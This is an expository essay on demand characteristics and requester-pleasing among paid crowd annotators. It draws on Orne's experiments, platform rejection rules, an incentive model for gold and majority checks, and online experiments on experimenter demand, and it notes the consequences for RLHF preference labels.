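# Demand characteristics and requester-pleasing among paid annotators

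## What demand characteristics are and how paid annotation works

Demand characteristics are cues in a study or task from which participants can infer what someone expects of them. Psychologists first worried about them in laboratory experiments, but the same worry applies to annotators, whom companies and researchers pay to label data or rate the responses of AI models. The requester sets the task, judges the work and pays for it. Annotators can often work out what answer the requester would like, and may give that answer instead of their own.

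For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and watched them decide which tweets were hate speech. One annotator, a woman in her forties with more than four years of experience, said that requesters usually write down what they count as hate speech, and that she follows their definition: "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules". So she labels some tweets as hateful that she doesn't consider hateful, and the dataset doesn't distinguish them from the ones she does.

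She also told the interviewers that on some matters she puts her own values above the instructions, and sometimes gets in trouble for it, so she was not meek in general. Following the rules was not obviously wrong either, since the requester wrote them and presumably meant them.

### Orne and the good subject

The term "demand characteristics" comes from Martin Orne of Harvard Medical School. While studying hypnosis in the late 1950s, he suspected that hypnotised people were acting out their idea of a hypnotised person. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe his test in *The Person Behind the Look*. Orne told one section of an introductory psychology course that hypnosis makes a person's dominant hand go rigid, a symptom he had invented, and staged a demonstration to match. An experimenter then tested volunteers from that section and another without knowing which lecture they had attended. Five of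 the nine from the first section showed rigidity in the dominant hand alone. None of the nine from the other section did, though three went rigid in both hands, which Orne attributed to the experimenter's repeated testing for rigidity.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, extended the idea to experiments in general. He wanted to compare the compliance of people under hypnosis with that of people in an ordinary waking state, so he looked for a task boring or pointless enough that waking people would refuse it. The experimenter gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each sheet good for 224 additions, took away their watch, and told them to keep working until he came back. He gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. Orne then made the task worse by having people pick up a card after every sheet that told them to tear the finished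 sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. They still kept working for several hours, with little sign of hostility, and explained afterwards that it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

In the best-known part of the paper, the experimenter asked some casual acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, asked them to do five push-ups. They asked "Why?" A similar group, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, responded to the same request with "Where?"

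Orne called this work "highly informal", with three or four people in each group. It shows that people who believe they are in an experiment will tolerate a lot, but it is not enough to estimate how many would, or how much their answers to an ordinary questionnaire would change.

Orne thought that volunteers share the experimenter's hope that the study will succeed, and want to have been useful. After sessions they often asked "Did I ruin the experiment?", which he took at least partly as a question about whether they had shown what the experimenter was trying to show. He called a person with that wish a "good subject". His claim most relevant to annotation is that taking part in an experiment is a kind of problem-solving. The participant tries to find out what the study is really for, then answers in a way that supports it. Anything can be a clue, including campus rumours, the recruitment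 notice, the experimenter's manner, the room and the procedure itself. Orne remarked that if a researcher gives the same test twice with some treatment in between, even the dullest student knows that the scores ought to change. One of his checks was to describe a procedure to people who had never gone through it and ask them what it was for. He compared participants to people playing a role largely without noticing, and did not think they were mostly scheming.

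One experiment in the paper is stronger evidence than the push-ups. Psychologists at the time were reporting strange mental effects in people who spent hours cut off from sight and sound, and Orne wondered how much of this came from the alarming release forms and the red panic button. So he gave one group the forms and the button but no sensory deprivation, and had them sit for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Ten control participants spent four hours in the same room without a panic button, knowing that they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at the fairly lenient 10% level.

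Orne also suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose "effectively but not obviously". If a cue is too faint, participants guess different purposes and no clear result emerges. If it is blatant, they realise what the experimenter expects and try so hard to be honest that their answers can shift the other way. His evidence was thin. He mentioned a finding by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal that experimenters biased their results less when they were paid for "good results", perhaps because the money made them too aware of what they hoped to find. Later work gives the idea some support. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 52 studies and reports that explicit cues shift responses slightly towards the hypothesis on average, but away from it in some settings.

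The honesty Orne had in mind may not carry over to paid labelling. A student who notices the experimenter's hopes may feel that science requires an honest report, but for an annotator, recognizing what the requester hopes for may be part of understanding the task.

### When a cue changes an answer

Rosnow and Rosenthal set out three conditions that must all hold before a cue changes what a person does: the person notices the cue, wants to comply with it, and is able to adjust the answer. Someone who has already given the most extreme answer on a scale, for example, cannot go any further. Annotators can nearly always adjust a label, since they can click "hateful" as easily as "not hateful", so a cue's effect on their labels depends almost entirely on whether they notice it and want to comply. When all three conditions hold, the result is a demand effect, a change in a person's answers caused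 by their belief about what the researcher or requester wants.

Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish the cue from its effect because one cue can have several effects. In the first step of their framework, people may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly, or have no guess at all. Those with a guess may then go along with it or work against it. To go along with it, a person can fake the answer or deliberately imagine their way into the experience, which makes the report true in a sense. A person can also produce the experience without realising that they are doing so, which Corneille and Lush call "phenomenological control" and which is most familiar from hypnosis.

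Annotators' wrong guesses about what a requester wants change labels just as right ones do. Suppose a requester wants only clear threats labeled, but an annotator thinks the requester wants anything nasty. The annotator, trying to help, will label too many items and make the data worse.

Requester-pleasing means giving the answer an annotator thinks the requester wants when the annotator's own judgment differs. Demand effects can also occur without it. If reading the requester's definition leads an annotator to see a tweet as hateful, the label changes but still matches the annotator's own judgment. Nobody could tell from the finished label which of the two had happened.

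Corneille and Lush set pay aside because, they reason, it gets participants to do a decent job without pushing them towards any particular hypothesis. This seems fair for most psychology experiments, where the fee is the same whatever a person answers. But in paid annotation, the requester can look at the answer before deciding whether to pay for it.

### From posting to payment

Amazon Mechanical Turk is the natural example because so much of the research on annotators took place there. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). A requester posted a batch of small tasks with instructions, a price, a time limit and, usually, conditions for entry. Hettiachchi and colleagues, for instance, admitted only annotators in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate (the share of their past tasks that requesters accepted)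 above 95%. An annotator who qualified accepted a task, followed the instructions and submitted the result. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work and pay, or to reject it. Rejecting work means refusing to accept it and, on many platforms, refusing to pay for it.

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* told annotators that a requester might reject their work if the requester believed that the answer was wrong, the task was not completed correctly, or the annotator had not followed the instructions. Amazon took no part in the decision. Annotators who disagreed could write to the requester, though Amazon warned that some requesters did not check their messages every day. An annotator with doubts could also return a task unfinished, which did not lower their rating but earned them nothing. These grounds for rejection did not distinguish a wrong answer to a factual question from an unwelcome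 answer to a question of opinion.

Other platforms have different rules for rejecting work. On Prolific, which recruits people mainly for research studies, a researcher may approve and pay for a submission, reject it, or ask the participant to withdraw it (after a technical fault, for example). If someone clearly tried but produced poor data, Prolific advises the researcher to consider paying them and leaving the data out of the analysis. Rejection is for people who made little effort, failed several attention checks or lied to qualify for the study. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* explains that researchers face a limit on rejections because each one damages the participant's standing, and that participants with too many rejections lose access to the platform.

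No requester can read every label in a large batch, so requesters commonly plant gold questions, which are items whose answers they have fixed in advance and use to score annotators. Appen, a data-labelling company, describes gold questions as the most important quality control on its platform. They make up an entry quiz and then appear at random among the real items, and the system can remove people who do badly on them. Masakhane's *Annotation quality control*, a guide from a research community that works on African languages, recommends much the same and adds that annotators should not know which items are planted. On Appen, annotators see the gold answer unless the requester switches on a setting called "Hide Answer", and Appen counts learning from the answer as a benefit. Gold questions can therefore teach annotators what the requester wants as well as test whether they know it.

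Scoring annotators against a requester's gold labels is fairly harmless when the question is whether a picture contains a dog, but it is stranger with hate speech. In the Hettiachchi study, three of the researchers, one of them a legal expert on hate speech, settled the gold labels for 140 tweets among themselves and acknowledged that the result was not ground truth. The annotators hardly agreed with one another either, scoring 0.149 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. For a question like that, the gold answer is the requester's considered opinion, and an annotator's accuracy measures how often they matched it.

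AI developers often buy their labels through a vendor. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities. The vendor's annotators then deliver labels in weekly batches. A fairly small contract, at around $500,000, might last six weeks, with the early weeks spent on calibration. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and lists the influence of their workplace on the labels as an open question.

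These annotators read a prompt and two responses and mark which response is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly record only which response won, not by how much, and this record is called a preference label. A separate model, the reward model, learns from a large number of these labels to give any response a score. In the standard method, if A's score is higher than B's by d, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−d), so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the AI model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The label doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing A, so the reward model learns from the same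 training example whether she liked A better or thought the company would.

### Requester-pleasing and its neighbours

Careless answering is the easiest behavior to distinguish from requester-pleasing. Requesters catch it with attention checks, which are questions that only test whether a person is reading carefully. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, part of the manual for an annotation tool, lists these separately from gold items, which track whether an annotator's answers match those of experts. Unusual speed is another sign of carelessness, and Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?* tells participants that researchers may reject work done much faster than expected. None of these checks would catch a requester-pleaser, because working out what a requester wants takes close reading, and the person doing it may well be the most diligent annotator on the job.

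Copying differs from requester-pleasing because an annotator who copies a label is neither judging the item nor guessing what the requester wants. Mechanical Turk forbade annotators to share their answers with anyone but the requester, and Appen suggests its "Hide Answer" setting partly to make sure that gold questions are not circulating. Copying can also spread requester-pleasing. If one annotator guesses what the requester wants and five others copy the guess, the six matching labels look like independent agreement.

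Another motive is the wish to look good. In the 1960s the psychologist Milton Rosenberg argued, against Orne, that participants care more about what the experimenter will think of them than about helping the study. Researchers tried to settle this with experiments in which going along with the study would make the participant look bad. In the first, by Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose, people protected their image. A modified replication found the reverse, and a third team got the original result again. Rosnow and Rosenthal conclude that several motives are at work and that each side was partly right. For annotators, wanting to help and wanting to look good usually lead to the same behavior, because the person they need to impress is the requester. The two motives conflict when giving the requester what they want would make the annotator look bad. A developer who asks which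 of two crude jokes is funnier presumably wants to know, and an annotator who picks the tamer one to seem decent is protecting their own reputation instead of helping the requester.

Following a stated rule is much harder to separate from requester-pleasing. Requesters write instructions so that annotators will set their own ideas aside, and often they are right to. A company that has defined hate speech for its moderators needs labels that match the definition, whatever the annotators think of it. Another of the nine people whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed made a sensible distinction. He uses his own idea of hate speech when the requester gives no definition, and follows the requester's definition when there is one. Neither is requester-pleasing, which begins when annotators infer more than the requester said and let that inference overrule their own judgment.

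People always infer more than they are told. Corneille and Lush give the example of "Can you hand me the pepper?", which is on its face a question about ability, though a sensible listener passes the pepper. Annotators have to interpret instructions in the same way, because no document covers every tweet, and an annotator who refused to guess at the requester's intentions would be close to useless. Some guesses supply what the requester meant but forgot to write down, while others replace the annotator's own opinion when the requester wanted it. Annotators often can't tell which kind of guess they are making.

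The woman who follows the rules may not be a requester-pleaser, because her remark fits two explanations. If the definition covers the tweet, she is doing her job. But if the definition leaves the tweet open, and she marks it hateful because this requester seems to want that, she is pleasing the requester.

The labelling half of the same study, with 109 other annotators, has this ambiguity in its design. In the first round, annotators chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech". In the second, with different tweets, they chose between "not hate speech" and five kinds of hate speech, each with a description and two examples. Four of the kinds had specific definitions. The fifth was for any other "content that you think ought to be tagged as hate speech", which is a request for the annotator's own opinion. In the second round, hate speech labels rose from 28% to 50% of all labels on tweets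 the researchers had judged harmless, and from 50% to 75% on tweets they had judged hateful.

The rise in hateful labels could be plain rule-following if the definitions were broader than the annotators' own ideas of hatred. But some of it could be requester-pleasing, if having five hateful options out of six suggested to annotators that this requester expected to find a lot of hatred. Some people may also have been clicking at random, which produces a hateful label half the time with two options and five times in six with six. The tweets had also changed, which may have affected the labels. The labels alone can't distinguish these explanations. That would require varying what annotators believe about the requester while keeping the items the same, or asking the annotators what they were doing.

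## Why pay and checking give annotators a reason to answer for the requester

### What a rejection costs

An annotator on Mechanical Turk who ignored a requester's definition of hate speech risked losing more than the few cents the task paid. If the requester rejected her work, her approval rate fell, and other requesters used that rate to decide whether she could take their tasks.

Amazon Mechanical Turk's technical documentation page *QualificationRequirement* describes the rules in force before the site closed. Amazon kept every annotator's approval rate at 100% until she had submitted 100 tasks, because a single rejection could otherwise have lowered it by several points. Amazon also counted her approved tasks, and requesters could set a minimum for either number. They could hide a task from everyone below the minimum, so an annotator might never learn what work she was missing.

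Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, recorded the language and speech tasks on offer during one week in August 2021. Requesters who set a minimum approval rate generally required more than 95%. An annotator at exactly 95% needs 19 approved tasks to make up for one rejection, and an annotator at 99% needs 99.

Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, reviewed blogs, forums and Amazon's own advice to requesters, and concluded that 5,000 approved tasks was a common requirement. Annotators on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach it, with a median of 2.25 months, or nearly 200 hours at 20 hours a week. Earlier research that Kummerfeld cites put the median wage at $4.14 an hour on tasks that required a minimum number of approved tasks, against $2.54 across the site, and found that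 four in five tasks open to newcomers paid less than 10 cents. One forum told new annotators to spend their first 1,000 tasks on "approval milestones rather than $$$". These figures are now dated, but they allow a rough estimate of what a rejection cost an annotator.

At the median pace a task took about 140 seconds, so the 99 approvals needed to offset one rejection took almost four hours. If the annotator earned $1.60 an hour less during that time, the gap between those two wages, the rejection cost her about $6 on top of the lost fee. This estimate is crude because the wages come from tasks with a minimum count, not a minimum approval rate. It also applies only to someone close to the threshold, since one rejection would hardly have affected an annotator with a nearly perfect record.

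An annotator had more to fear from a mass rejection. Huynh and colleagues describe requesters who disliked their results and refused to pay for any of the batch, including the good work, sometimes when the requesters' own instructions were at fault. If an annotator with 5,000 approved tasks and no rejections then had 200 tasks rejected, her approval rate would have dropped from 100% to about 96%.

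Prolific gives annotators more protection. Its *Who should I reject?* forbids researchers to reject someone because their accuracy fell below a threshold, and researchers have to pay for the answers even if they can't use them. A participant who honestly disagrees with a gold answer therefore shouldn't be rejected or lose pay. Prolific also makes researchers reject submissions one at a time, which discourages mass rejection. But participants still have reason to avoid rejection. Researchers can filter people by approval rate, and participants can't see which filters a researcher has used. Participants who lose their accounts over rejections can't rejoin, according to Prolific's *Methodological justification pack*.

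Connect, a rival platform run by the company CloudResearch, has looser rules. CloudResearch's *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?* tells participants that a researcher may reject a survey they "completed incorrectly", which could cover a lot. Connect also has a "Reject and Pay" button for researchers whose ethics boards require them to pay everyone. CloudResearch's *Manage Participants* recommends using it for poor work, because the rejection still counts against the participant's approval rating. A rejection can therefore hurt participants even when they are paid. Participants can't see the rating, according to CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings*, but researchers can filter by it.

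Good pay doesn't remove the worry, and may add to it. Prolific enforces a minimum of $8 an hour, so someone who loses an account there loses more than an annotator who was earning $2.54.

Both platforms mainly serve researchers, but Prolific also sells labelling to AI developers. Prolific's *Access the top 1% of AI taskers, on demand* offers annotators who rank AI responses and "align with your criteria without drifting over time". A developer who buys the service because of that promise is paying for agreement with its criteria, so annotators who want more of this work have a reason to agree.

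### A model of one label

Mechanical Turk requesters could upload an answer key for their gold questions. According to Amazon's *Assignment Review Policies*, the site would then automatically reject anyone who matched the key too rarely. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this could affect a single label.

Suppose an annotator compares two responses and prefers A. She thinks there is a probability r that the answer in the requester's key is B. The requester checks a share c of the items, and she can't tell which ones. If a check finds a mismatch with the key, she loses L in pay and reputation. Answering against her own view puts a burden h on her, which includes a bad conscience and the effort of working out what somebody else wants.

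If she answers A, she expects to lose c × r × L. If she answers B, she expects to lose c × (1 − r) × L, plus h. So B is the cheaper answer when

c(2r − 1)L > h

Suppose an annotator thinks the answer is A but is 70% sure that the requester's key says B. The requester checks one item in ten, and a mismatch on a checked item costs her $5. Answering A then costs her 35 cents on average, and answering B costs 15 cents plus h, the value she puts on giving her own opinion. She switches to B if h is below 20 cents. Twenty cents is more than twice what most tasks open to newcomers on Mechanical Turk paid.

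Five dollars is probably too much for one mismatch, since one mismatch rarely gets anyone rejected. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases* gives an example in which an annotator checks 20 photos for inappropriate content. Five of the photos have known answers, and she has to match four of them. If she falls short, the photos just go to another annotator. If the requester rejected her instead, at a cost of $6, a mismatch would matter only if she also missed exactly one of the other four. If she usually matches 80% of known answers, the chance of that is about 41%, so a mismatch would cost her about $2.50 on average. But the requester now checks a quarter of the items instead of a tenth. If she is still 70% sure of the key, she switches when h is below about 25 cents. For an annotator who usually matches 95%, the threshold is about 10 cents.

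Hidden checks also affect the labels that the requester never checks. In the first example, the requester checks only one label in ten, but the annotator has the same reason to change all ten because any of them might be the one checked. If she could recognise the gold questions, she would answer those to suit the requester and give her own opinion on the rest. Hiding the gold questions, as Masakhane advises, makes them much better at catching careless annotators, but it also spreads requester-pleasing across the dataset.

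Participants can pass Prolific's attention checks without guessing the researcher's opinion. Under the rules in Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?*, a valid check is either an instruction to click a particular answer or an absurd question, such as whether participants swim across the Atlantic to get to work. An attentive person can therefore answer everything else honestly without risk.

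The incentive also depends on how well the annotator can guess the key. At r = 0.5 she has no idea which answer is in the key, so she may as well answer honestly. At r = 0.9 the 20 cents in the first example become 40. Detailed instructions, worked examples and gold questions that show the answer afterwards make labels more consistent, but they also teach annotators the requester's taste, which makes it easier to guess which opinions will cost them money.

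When a question has a correct answer, guessing what is in the answer key usually does no harm. If an annotator sees a cat in a picture but is 70% sure that the key has "dog", she should look at the picture again. The key is probably right, so her best guess about the key is also her best guess about the animal, and the threat of rejection makes her more accurate. (If she knows that the key is wrong, she has a reason to repeat the mistake.) But if the question is which of two responses she likes better, the requester's preference is not evidence of her own, so she can match the key and still give a false answer.

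The model leaves out the option of returning a task unfinished. Kummerfeld posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked people to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a document. It drew 216 completed submissions, while 657 people opened it and returned it. Returns were more common in the groups that scored best, which suggested to Kummerfeld that people were selecting themselves out. That task was fiddly rather than controversial, but if annotators who dislike a requester's definition of hate speech also leave, the labels will lean towards that definition even if everyone who stays is honest.

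### When annotators score one another

A requester without an answer key can compare annotators with one another. Mechanical Turk had a tool for this. Its *HIT Review Policies* ("HIT" was Amazon's name for a task) gives an example in which three annotators answer four questions. On the first, two write "coat" and one writes "sweater", so "coat" becomes the agreed answer. On the second, two write "blue" and one writes "green". All three agree on the third. They give three different answers to the fourth, so it is left out of the scores. The first annotator gets a score of 100% and the other two get 66%.

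The requester could tell the site to reject everyone below a chosen score. With a cutoff of 70%, two of these three people would lose their pay, one for "sweater" and the other for "green".

An annotator who knows about this rule has to predict what the others will say. Suppose again that she prefers A, and that she thinks each of two other annotators will independently answer B with probability q. If she answers A, she is in the minority only when both of them answer B, which has probability q². If she answers B, she is in the minority with probability (1 − q)². The difference is 2q − 1, the same expression as before, except that q now refers to the other annotators' answers instead of the key. At q = 0.7, she is in the minority 49% of the time if she answers A and 9% if she answers B.

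Majority scoring needs no answer key, so the requester can apply it to every item, and c rises from 0.1 to 1. If a mismatch still cost $5, the annotator would switch whenever h was below $2. Each mismatch would probably cost less in practice, since so many items count towards the score, but she would no longer have unchecked items on which she could safely give her own opinion.

Now suppose that all three annotators prefer A, but each expects the other two to answer B. If the penalty is large enough, they all answer B and all score 100%. If each had expected the others to answer A, they would all have answered A and scored just as well. The result therefore depends on what the annotators, who have probably never met, expect of one another.

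However, the annotators have all read the same title, instructions and examples. If these suggest that the requester would like B, each annotator can assume that the others noticed too. A shared guess about the requester can therefore determine everyone's answers, even if the requester has no answer key and never meant to favour B. The requester then receives unanimous labels for a response that nobody preferred, and will probably take the agreement as a sign of quality.

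Requesters could also combine the two methods. In another version of Amazon's photo example, the site leaves an annotator's answers out of the comparison if she matches fewer than four of the five known answers. The majority answer then comes only from annotators who mostly agree with the requester's key.

Majority scoring does less harm when annotators expect others to see what they see, because then they can report it. It is hardest on someone who knows that her view is unusual, such as an annotator who recognises that people in her own community use a certain insult affectionately. She may be the only annotator who understands a tweet containing that insult, but she also has the strongest reason to hide her interpretation. Some payment rules try to remove this penalty, including Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

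### Why the incentive may be weak

Most requesters approve nearly everything. CloudResearch reports that almost 90% of researchers rejected less than 1% of submissions on Mechanical Turk. Huynh and colleagues looked up requesters on TurkerView, a site where annotators review them, and found no recorded rejections for 62 of the 72 with information. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), Mechanical Turk automatically approved work that requesters hadn't reviewed after 30 days. Prolific does so after 21.

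Four of those 72 requesters had rejected more than a quarter of the work they received. If only those four punished mismatches, and an annotator couldn't tell them from the rest, the 20 cents in the first example would shrink to about one cent. But many annotators could tell them apart, because sites like TurkerView exist to help them avoid bad requesters.

Low rejection rates are weaker evidence than they seem, though. CloudResearch's figure describes researchers, who it says are often reluctant to reject anyone because of ethics boards and concern for participants. Companies that buy labels may be less lenient. A low rate could also mean that the threat of rejection works, since requesters would have little reason to reject annotators who had all learned to give them what they wanted.

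Annotators can also earn a good reputation by working carefully instead of guessing what the requester wants. Kummerfeld recruited 15 groups of up to 15 annotators, sorted by approval rate and number of approved tasks, and gave them the document task and a task rating the sentiment of short texts. Groups with approval rates below 99% did consistently worse on both. In the document task, fewer than a quarter of their members reached an acceptable score. Since that task has correct answers, the simplest explanation is that people with high approval rates are more careful or more skilled. The sentiment task is harder to interpret because Kummerfeld compared the ratings with an existing set of labels, which someone could match either by reading closely or by predicting well what other people would say.

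Kummerfeld worried that this result would lead requesters to demand even higher approval rates, which would make annotators more vulnerable to unfair rejections. So a measure that identifies good workers can also give them more reason to please the requester.

Annotators may instead not try to work out what the requester wants. Huynh and colleagues suggest that people on badly paid tasks spend less time reading the instructions, which contain most of the clues. The instructions may not help much anyway, since they were incomplete for 12 of the 56 different tasks that Huynh and colleagues could open. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 requesters for *The Problems with Proxies* and found that they chose annotators and checked their work with improvised tests, some reasonable and some arbitrary. An annotator can hardly predict an arbitrary test, so r stays close to 0.5 and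 she has little to gain by giving up her own answer.

The annotator may have no answer of her own to give up. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) argues that some labels don't record a preference at all, because the annotator has no opinion or makes one up when asked. Such an annotator isn't strictly a requester-pleaser, since she has no judgment to override. But she loses almost nothing by choosing B, so h is close to zero, and even a faint idea of what the requester wants is enough to decide the label. Annotators who compare AI responses must often face two that seem about equally good to them, and a requester could influence those labels most easily.

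## Experiments that tell online participants what the researcher wants

Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people act on an incentive to please the requester. They tell some participants what result the researchers expect, then compare their answers with those of participants who were told nothing or were told that the researchers expect the opposite. Most of these participants came from Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where they had approval rates to protect, as annotators do. But they were answering surveys and playing games for small amounts of money instead of labelling data, and the researchers rarely paid them more for giving the expected answer.

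### Pushing people in both directions

The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), describe a participant who wants to make the choice that suits her and also wants to please the researcher. In slightly simplified notation, she picks the action a that maximises

v(a) + φ × b × a

Here v(a) is what the action is worth to her for its own sake, and φ is how much she cares about pleasing the researcher. Her belief about what the researcher wants is b, which runs from −1 (she is sure it's a low number) to +1 (she is sure it's a high one). If she doesn't care, or has no idea what the researcher wants, the second term is zero and she does what she would have done anyway. De Quidt and colleagues call this her "natural" action.

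The model also suggests that participants with the weakest views will be easiest to influence. Suppose that moving a distance x from her natural action lowers a participant's utility by kx²/2. She then moves by φb/k, so she moves further when k is smaller. In a task about how much to give a stranger, k is large for someone with firm views on the amount and close to zero for someone with no view.

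Researchers can't observe how people would naturally act, because any participant may have guessed what the study is for. In the bounding method, de Quidt and colleagues tell some participants that the researchers expect high numbers and others that they expect low ones. If people would rather oblige than defy, and if the announcement outweighs whatever they had already guessed, the first group's average will be at or above the natural average and the second group's will be at or below it, so the natural average must lie between the two.

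In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Those who read that the researchers expected people to "give more to the other participant than they normally would" gave 38.2 cents on average. Those who read "less" instead of "more" gave 31.8 cents, and a third group, which read neither sentence, gave 31.3 cents. If the method's assumptions hold, people with no wish to please the researchers would give between about 32 and 38 cents on average, and such a wish could have shifted the third group's average by at most about 6 cents. The third group's average was slightly below that range, but well within sampling error.

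The assumption that the researchers' message outweighs a participant's earlier guesses can fail. Suppose the design of a study has given her a belief of b = 0.3, so she leans towards thinking the researcher wants a high number. She then reads that the researchers expect a low one. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that this sentence is informative rather than noise, the model's updating rule gives her a new belief of (0.3 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.6), or about −0.37, and she gives less than her natural amount, as the method requires. But if she thinks the chance is only 20%, her belief becomes about +0.11, so she still gives more than her natural amount and the supposed lower bound is too high.

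Researchers can also put bounds on the difference between two groups. In another task, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Some earned a bonus of a cent per 100 points, and others earned only their fee. When the researchers made no request about effort, the bonus raised the average score by 541 points. To find the lowest plausible effect, de Quidt and colleagues asked the bonus group to work less hard and the other group to work harder. The bonus group still scored 177 points more. Swapping the two requests gave the highest plausible effect, 949 points. So a wish to please can't account for the whole effect of pay on effort, though it could account for a good part of it.

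### Expecting something and asking for a favor

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments in 2016 and 2017, with about 16,000 participants from Mechanical Turk and 3,000 from a panel that resembled the US population. The 11 tasks included sharing money, pressing keys, investing, choosing between money now and money later, bargaining with strangers, deciding whether to trust them, and reporting coin flips that participants could lie about.

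The researchers used two kinds of announcement, a weak cue and a strong cue. In the weak cue, already described, they said what they expected participants to do. In the strong cue, they told participants "You will do us a favor if you" give more, work harder, and so on.

The weak cue produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between people who read "more" and people who read "less". (A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person; in the sharing game it was about 26 cents.) In most tasks the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The strong cue produced an average gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. In the sharing game, people asked to give more as a favor gave 43.4 cents of their dollar, while those asked to give less gave 25.1 cents.

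Participants probably understood the two cues about equally well. When de Quidt and colleagues asked afterwards what the study was trying to show, both cues had shifted people's answers by similar amounts. A demand effect requires participants to notice the cue, want to comply and be able to, and the strong cue seems to have had a larger effect mainly because asking for a favor made them want to comply. Participants who only know what a researcher expects may see no reason to act on it. The model also allows for the possibility that the favor made people surer of a belief they already held, which a question with two possible answers wouldn't detect.

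In the last experiment, about 1,000 Mechanical Turk participants made the same choice twice, first with no cue and then with the strong one. About 65%, whom de Quidt and colleagues call compliers, moved in the direction the researchers had asked for. Another 30% gave the same answer again, and the remaining 5%, called defiers, moved the other way. Defiers are a problem for the method because their "more" answer is lower than their "less" answer, but there were so few that correcting for them hardly changed the bounds.

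De Quidt and colleagues also estimated how much people in the key-pressing task valued pleasing the researcher. Being certain that the researchers wanted hard work raised people's effort about as much as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points would have. At a typical score of 1,900 points, that is less than four cents for ten minutes' work.

Some researchers had worried that people on Mechanical Turk would be unusually eager to please because they needed requesters to accept their work. Members of the representative panel had less experience of such studies, yet they responded to both cues almost exactly as the Mechanical Turk participants did. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that a general worry about approval makes people more obliging. But the cues didn't suggest that approval depended on the answer, so a participant who gave 20 cents instead of 40 had no particular reason to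 expect a rejection.

### Paying for the expected answer

The political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, came closer to making payment depend on the answer. They repeated five well-known experimental designs in five surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one design, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw an article stressing the group's right to free speech. The other designs varied which news outlet offered an article, whether the name on a résumé suggested a white or an African American applicant, whether a country developing nuclear weapons was a democracy, and whether a man on welfare was lazy or unlucky.

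Before each task, some participants read nothing extra, some read a hint about the study's purpose, and some read the hypothesis itself. In one survey, different groups read opposite hypotheses. Mummolo and Peterson then checked whether knowing the hypothesis changed the effect the original study was designed to measure. If stressing free speech raises support for a rally by 13 points among people told nothing and by 18 points among people told the hypothesis, the demand effect is 5 points.

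The experiments showed no consistent demand effect. Stressing free speech raised support by 13 points when participants were told nothing about the hypothesis, by 18 when they were given a hint, and by 9 when they were told it in full. The differences between these effects could be due to chance. In the first news experiment, people's preference for outlets friendly to their party fell from 20 points to 7 when they learned that the researchers were looking for it. The second news experiment did not reproduce this apparent defiance.

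Many participants didn't take in the hypothesis, though. About a third of those told nothing picked it from a list after the task, and a full statement beforehand raised that share by only 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in the first news experiment. If a statement reaches an extra fifth of participants and moves each of them by 10 points, the average moves by 2 points. The news experiment's standard errors of 4 or 5 points were too large to detect that. A fifth may be too low, because some people may have understood the statement but forgotten it by the time they saw the list. Still, if most participants miss the cue, the study can't show much about how people respond when they notice it.

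Mummolo and Peterson then told some participants the hypothesis and added, "If your responses support this theory, you will receive a $0.25 bonus payment!" This worked on Mechanical Turk, where participants were normally 9 points less willing to attack a country if it was a democracy. The difference grew to 10 points with the hypothesis alone and 23 with the hypothesis and the bonus. In the welfare experiment, calling the man lazy instead of unlucky raised support for tighter rules by 55 points when participants were not told the hypothesis, 58 when they were told it and 60 when they were also offered the bonus, a change on the border of statistical significance.

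The welfare result looks much weaker, but the original effect was already so large that the bonus could add little to it. As a rough calculation, suppose that some participants responded to the bonus by giving the most extreme answer that fitted the theory, which would produce an effect of 100 points among them, and that everyone else ignored the bonus. About 15% of participants would have to do this to raise the first effect from 9 points to 23, and about 11% to raise the second from 55 to 60, so the bonus would have influenced a similar minority both times. The share would be larger if people shifted their answers only part of the way.

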